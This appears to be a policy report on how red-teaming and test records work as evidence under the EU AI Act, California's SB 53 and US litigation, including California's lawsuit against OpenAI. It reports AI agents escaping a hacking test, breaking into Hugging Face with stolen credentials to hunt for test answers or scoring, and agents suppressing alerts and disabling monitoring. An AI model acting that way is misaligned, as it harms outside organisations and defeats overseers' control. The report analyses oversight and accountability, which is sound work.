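CAISI and UK AISI test models only when developers let them, but the European Commission and California's attorney general can legally compel a developer to hand over information. Both demanded information from OpenAI in autumn 2026 after its AI agents broke out of a test. A company that writes a test record to justify a launch may therefore have to defend that record in an investigation or a lawsuit.

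### What must developers record under EU law?

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of those with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. These developers must evaluate each model with standardised, up-to-date methods, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", or red-teaming (the Act's text, as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*). They must also report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

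The details come from the Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily use to show that they comply. Most leading Western developers signed it, but Meta did not, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. The report covers the model, its systemic risks, the measures against them, the reasons for releasing the model, and any external evaluation, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code*.

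Companies that don't sign must prove that they comply in some other way and tell the AI Office what they have done, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

### What can the Commission demand?

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The table shows how it could use its main powers on a model like Fable 5.

| Provision | Power | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
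| Article 91 | Demand the required documents and any other information needed to check compliance | Ask whether anyone tried the Firefox jailbreak on the released model |
| Article 92 | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so | Finish the kind of attack that UK AISI had to leave incomplete |
| Article 93 | Request fixes, limits on availability, withdrawal or recall | Request a stronger classifier |
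| Article 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Punish a misleading answer about the tests |

For a company with sales of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with sales below €500 million. Under Article 101, the Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

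A developer's lawyers may answer a request for information, but under Article 91 the company remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading. The Next Web quotes Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, as saying that refusing a request or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own". Before August the Commission had to rely more on persuasion. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it.

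Article 92 allows an evaluation when the documents are insufficient, or when the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the practical rules. Evaluators can ask for the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure it runs on, and every level of access the developer's employees have. METR has similar access at Anthropic, but only because Anthropic offered it.

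The Commission can also make a developer switch off its logging, so the developer can't see what the evaluators tried. This stops the developer from training its next model on the test, but also leaves it without its own record to check against the Commission's results.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, a developer can end a case early by offering to reduce a systemic risk, if the Commission accepts the offer and makes it binding. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but it needs initial evidence that the developer broke the Act. The US Commerce Department withdrew Fable 5 under export-control law without giving its reasons.

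A developer facing a fine gets at least 21 days to reply to the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct in question. Each request for documents restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. A company that deletes its red-teaming logs after one year may have no evidence left to defend a launch.

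### What does California require?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

- publish a safety framework and follow it
- publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators
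- report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury
- regularly send that office a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. If a developer announced that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, but its logs contained one from the week before launch, the logs would be the main evidence against it. If the logs contained only failed attacks and someone found a jailbreak a month after launch, they would support a defence of good faith.

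*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. Singer and colleagues want California to build up its capacity for evaluation and ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers now works for Anthropic, and another for the Office of Emergency Services.

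Incident reporting needs attention because it is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face. Most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident requires an injury, a death or harm from an actual catastrophe. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this reveals a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to provoke hacking, so its duty to report the break-in depends on how a court would read the exception for tests.

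New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, follows a similar approach. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Illinois has adopted a similar framework.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a supposedly isolated environment. The agents got out, compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and entered Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to the complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said that the agents accessed five customer datasets and were apparently looking for the answers to the test. METR,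 which investigated separately, thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena on the 30th, and sued on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, in breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also argues that developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares.

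Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 testing incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. If it counted a million misled users instead, the penalty could reach $5 billion.

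The complaint uses OpenAI's disclosures as evidence. The table draws on Xinhua and Boone's (2026) Associated Press report, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

| Evidence | How it helps California | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had disclosed only 27 publicly | OpenAI knew of a wider problem than the public did | The gap proves deception only if OpenAI's public statements implied that the list was complete |
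| In early October, OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | Promises of close monitoring may have been misleading | The report came after the break-in |
| A month later, OpenAI published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise | The danger is continuing, so a court order is needed | A general finding doesn't show that any particular safeguard was inadequate |

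Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Neither autumn report can prove this alone, because neither establishes what OpenAI knew before July. Earlier test logs, internal warnings and risk assessments would be much better evidence. These records could also be decisive for the nuisance claim. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint indoors because they had known it was dangerous.

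OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. It also points to the technical and independent reports it has published since July, and to its stronger safeguards. The comparison with other companies is partly fair, because Anthropic and Google have both disclosed that their models accessed outside systems during tests. But in US negligence law a whole industry can be careless, so a common practice isn't a complete defence. And if other developers had seen agents escape before July, their experience would make the break-in easier to foresee.

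The court hasn't yet decided whether a break-in during a private test can be a public nuisance, or whether OpenAI's safety promises were misleading.

### Does EU law cover a test that goes wrong?

The European Commission is asking both OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents. The AI Office sent formal requests after it found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said that the Commission's first requests to developers covered security, external evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

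Bloomberg's sources said the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisation in the EU. Formal investigations could begin in December or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

The companies' best legal argument may be that the AI Act doesn't apply to research and testing. Article 2(8), quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. The agents were taking part in hacking tests, which clearly count as testing.

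The Commission could point out that the exemption ends when a model goes on the market, so it may not protect a test of a model that customers could already use. It could also point out that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and that the agents attacked real servers. The companies could answer that the Act uses "testing in real-world conditions" for planned trials outside a laboratory, not for accidents.

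A broader reply is that a developer who sells a model can't treat everything before the sale as irrelevant. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that arise from a model's development, and signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) accept that models should be evaluated throughout their life cycle. Bloomberg's sources suggested such a theory, under which the escapes would count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

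Article 2(6) contains a separate exemption for models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo (2025), who works at Apollo Research, reads it narrowly in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, comparing it with EU chemicals law. That law treats an experiment as scientific research only if it uses less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions. A pilot plant for a new product doesn't qualify. By analogy, a model that a company intends to sell wouldn't be solely for scientific research, and a test that agents can escape wouldn't meet the requirement for controlled conditions.

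However, the analogy doesn't override Article 2(8). Pistillo concludes that testing a model before a company starts using it internally arguably falls outside the Act, but the internal use that follows is mostly covered. SB 53 avoids part of this problem because it explicitly mentions internal use.

OpenAI could also argue that the Commission can't fine it over the break-in, which happened before the Commission's power to impose fines began on 2 August. The Commission could reply that the duties had applied since August 2025. No court has ruled on the exemption or the timing. A misleading answer to the Commission now, however, would be a new offence.

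### How can the same record help both sides?

Suppose the publisher's testers find three weaknesses that each let them get an ending out of its chatbot. The publisher fixes two and launches the chatbot. A reader then uses the third to get the ending of an unpublished novel and posts it, and the novelist sues. The publisher can use the test log to show that it looked for leaks and fixed most of those it found, but the novelist can also use the log to show that the publisher knew about the third weakness.

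If someone had used Fable 5 for a serious attack in June, its system card would be equally useful to both sides of the dispute. Anthropic could cite the many attacks that failed in testing, and the victim could cite UK AISI's partial jailbreak.

Much would then depend on what Anthropic had written down about the decision. Before the launch, it might have recorded that the jailbreak couldn't reliably complete long tasks, that monitoring would probably catch an attacker who tried, and that the company would update the classifiers within days. Even if that reasoning was wrong, it would show that someone had considered the danger. If the file contained the finding but no response to it, the record would hurt Anthropic more than it helped.

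### Which records carry the most weight?

Courts usually let one side use the other side's own statements against it. A developer faces more obstacles in relying on its own statements, because they may count as hearsay, meaning statements made outside court and offered as proof that they are true. An opponent can therefore easily use a jailbreak disclosed in a developer's system card, while the developer may need a witness to support the card's favorable claims about its safeguards.

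California courts can accept a business record despite the hearsay rule if staff made it at about the time of the event, in the normal course of their work, and in a way that makes it trustworthy. A log that testers filled in during each session fits this description far better than a summary that executives approved for launch day, so the log is more useful to the developer as evidence.

The strength of a test record as evidence also depends on who wrote it. Anthropic's report that CAISI found its safeguards "extraordinarily strong" is second-hand, and Anthropic benefits from it. CAISI's own test notes would be much stronger evidence. UK AISI's partial jailbreak carries more weight because the institute described it publicly and Anthropic included it in the system card despite having an interest in disputing it.

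A judge will also want to know whether anyone can repeat the test. To repeat the Fable 5 test, an expert would need the classifiers from June, which Anthropic has since changed. Even with those, a new team might succeed by using a technique that nobody knew in June. That would prove the weakness existed, but not that Anthropic should have found it.

### Can a developer keep its records private?

Confidentiality rules mostly protect records from the public and competitors, not from the authorities. In an EU case, the Commission can require a company to mark its business secrets, justify each claim, and describe what it has removed. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the case involves another company's secrets, normally only named outside lawyers and experts see them. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law. It also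 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must keep the unredacted version for five years.

Legal privilege is stronger, since it can keep a document from the other side altogether. It is settled US law that privilege protects what a client tells a lawyer but not the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn* (1981). An engineer's email asking a lawyer whether a jailbreak creates liability may be privileged, but the existence of the jailbreak isn't.

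A developer might try to protect a whole red-teaming campaign from disclosure by having its lawyers commission it. Capital One tried something similar after a data breach in 2019, when its law firm hired investigators to write a report. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand the report over, because it would have needed much the same work for business reasons. The ruling doesn't bind California's courts, but pre-launch tests look even more like ordinary business, since developers need them to decide on a release and EU law requires them.

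Privilege may be narrower in Europe. The Court of Justice decided in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) that privilege does not cover a company's communications with its in-house lawyers in the Commission's competition investigations. Courts have not yet tested whether the same rule applies under the AI Act.

### Can a company gain by knowing less?

If a known danger leads to a heavier penalty than an unknown one, a company may prefer not to look for dangers. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a serious flaw. If it does, there is a 10 per cent chance of an attack that causes $400 million of harm. Another week of testing would cost $500,000 and would certainly find the flaw. Repairing it would delay the launch, at a cost of $15 million.

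Suppose also that a court would make the company pay $100 million if it didn't know about the flaw, but the full $400 million if it did. Without the test, the company's expected legal cost is

0.2 × 0.1 × $100 million = $2 million

With the test, it would repair any flaw it found, because launching regardless would carry an expected cost of $40 million. Testing and repair together would cost on average

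$0.5 million + 0.2 × $15 million = $3.5 million

The company saves $1.5 million by skipping the test, although the test would have prevented $8 million of expected harm to the public. If a rule made the company liable for the full $400 million when it skipped a standard test, its expected cost without the test would rise to $8 million, and testing would be cheaper.

Even when test records could be used against them, companies have reasons to test, such as protecting their reputation and avoiding the cost of repairing a product after launch. But they may keep fewer records of the tests. Staff may discuss a jailbreak by phone, describe it vaguely, or delete drafts. US courts can punish a company for destroying evidence once a lawsuit is foreseeable, but they can do much less if staff never made a record.

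### Which rules would encourage honest testing?

Lawmakers could offer a safe harbour, which protects a company from some penalties if it behaves in a specified way. Under the one in American aviation, the regulator generally doesn't penalise pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes to a NASA-run programme within ten days. A similar rule for AI could prevent courts from treating a test result as proof of fault if the developer had promptly reported the problem and fixed it before launch.

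Existing law gives developers limited protection. In California, a repair made after an accident generally can't be used as evidence of negligence, because lawmakers didn't want to discourage repairs. It is debatable whether this rule would keep OpenAI's new safeguards out of Bonta's case, which isn't an ordinary negligence claim. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account any commitments the developer made under the Code of Practice. But in 1996 a California appeals court refused to create a general privilege for companies' self-critical reports, so a broad safe harbour would need new legislation.

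The main objection to a safe harbour is that victims would lose evidence. A company could also report every weakness it found, fix the easy ones, and claim protection for the rest. A safe harbour should therefore exclude false statements and serious flaws that the developer did not fix. It should also let victims prove the same facts from other sources.

A duty to keep records deals more directly with missing notes. The law could list the minimum contents of a red-teaming log, such as the version tested, the hours spent, the successful attacks and the reason for stopping. If an entry were missing, a court could presume that it would have been unfavourable to the developer. Developers can fairly object that detailed logs would contain working jailbreaks that a thief could use. They could store the attack techniques separately under tighter security, and keep the dates, results and decisions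 where investigators can easily reach them. Even a complete log would not prove that the testing was good, because a company could fill in every entry without testing seriously.

Neutral retesting helps when the two sides disagree about what a weakness lets someone do. In June it could have settled whether Amazon's technique worked on tasks that only Mythos-class models can do. Article 92 already gives the Commission this option. But retesting is slow and can't show what a company knew on launch day, so regulators and courts still need the original records.

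It is also hard to find neutral testers. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Gray Swan ran Anthropic's bounties, Accenture works for Anthropic, and Apollo Research has an agreement with OpenAI. Such ties don't automatically disqualify an expert, but if the Commission applied the rules strictly, it would exclude many of the people who know most about attacking frontier models.
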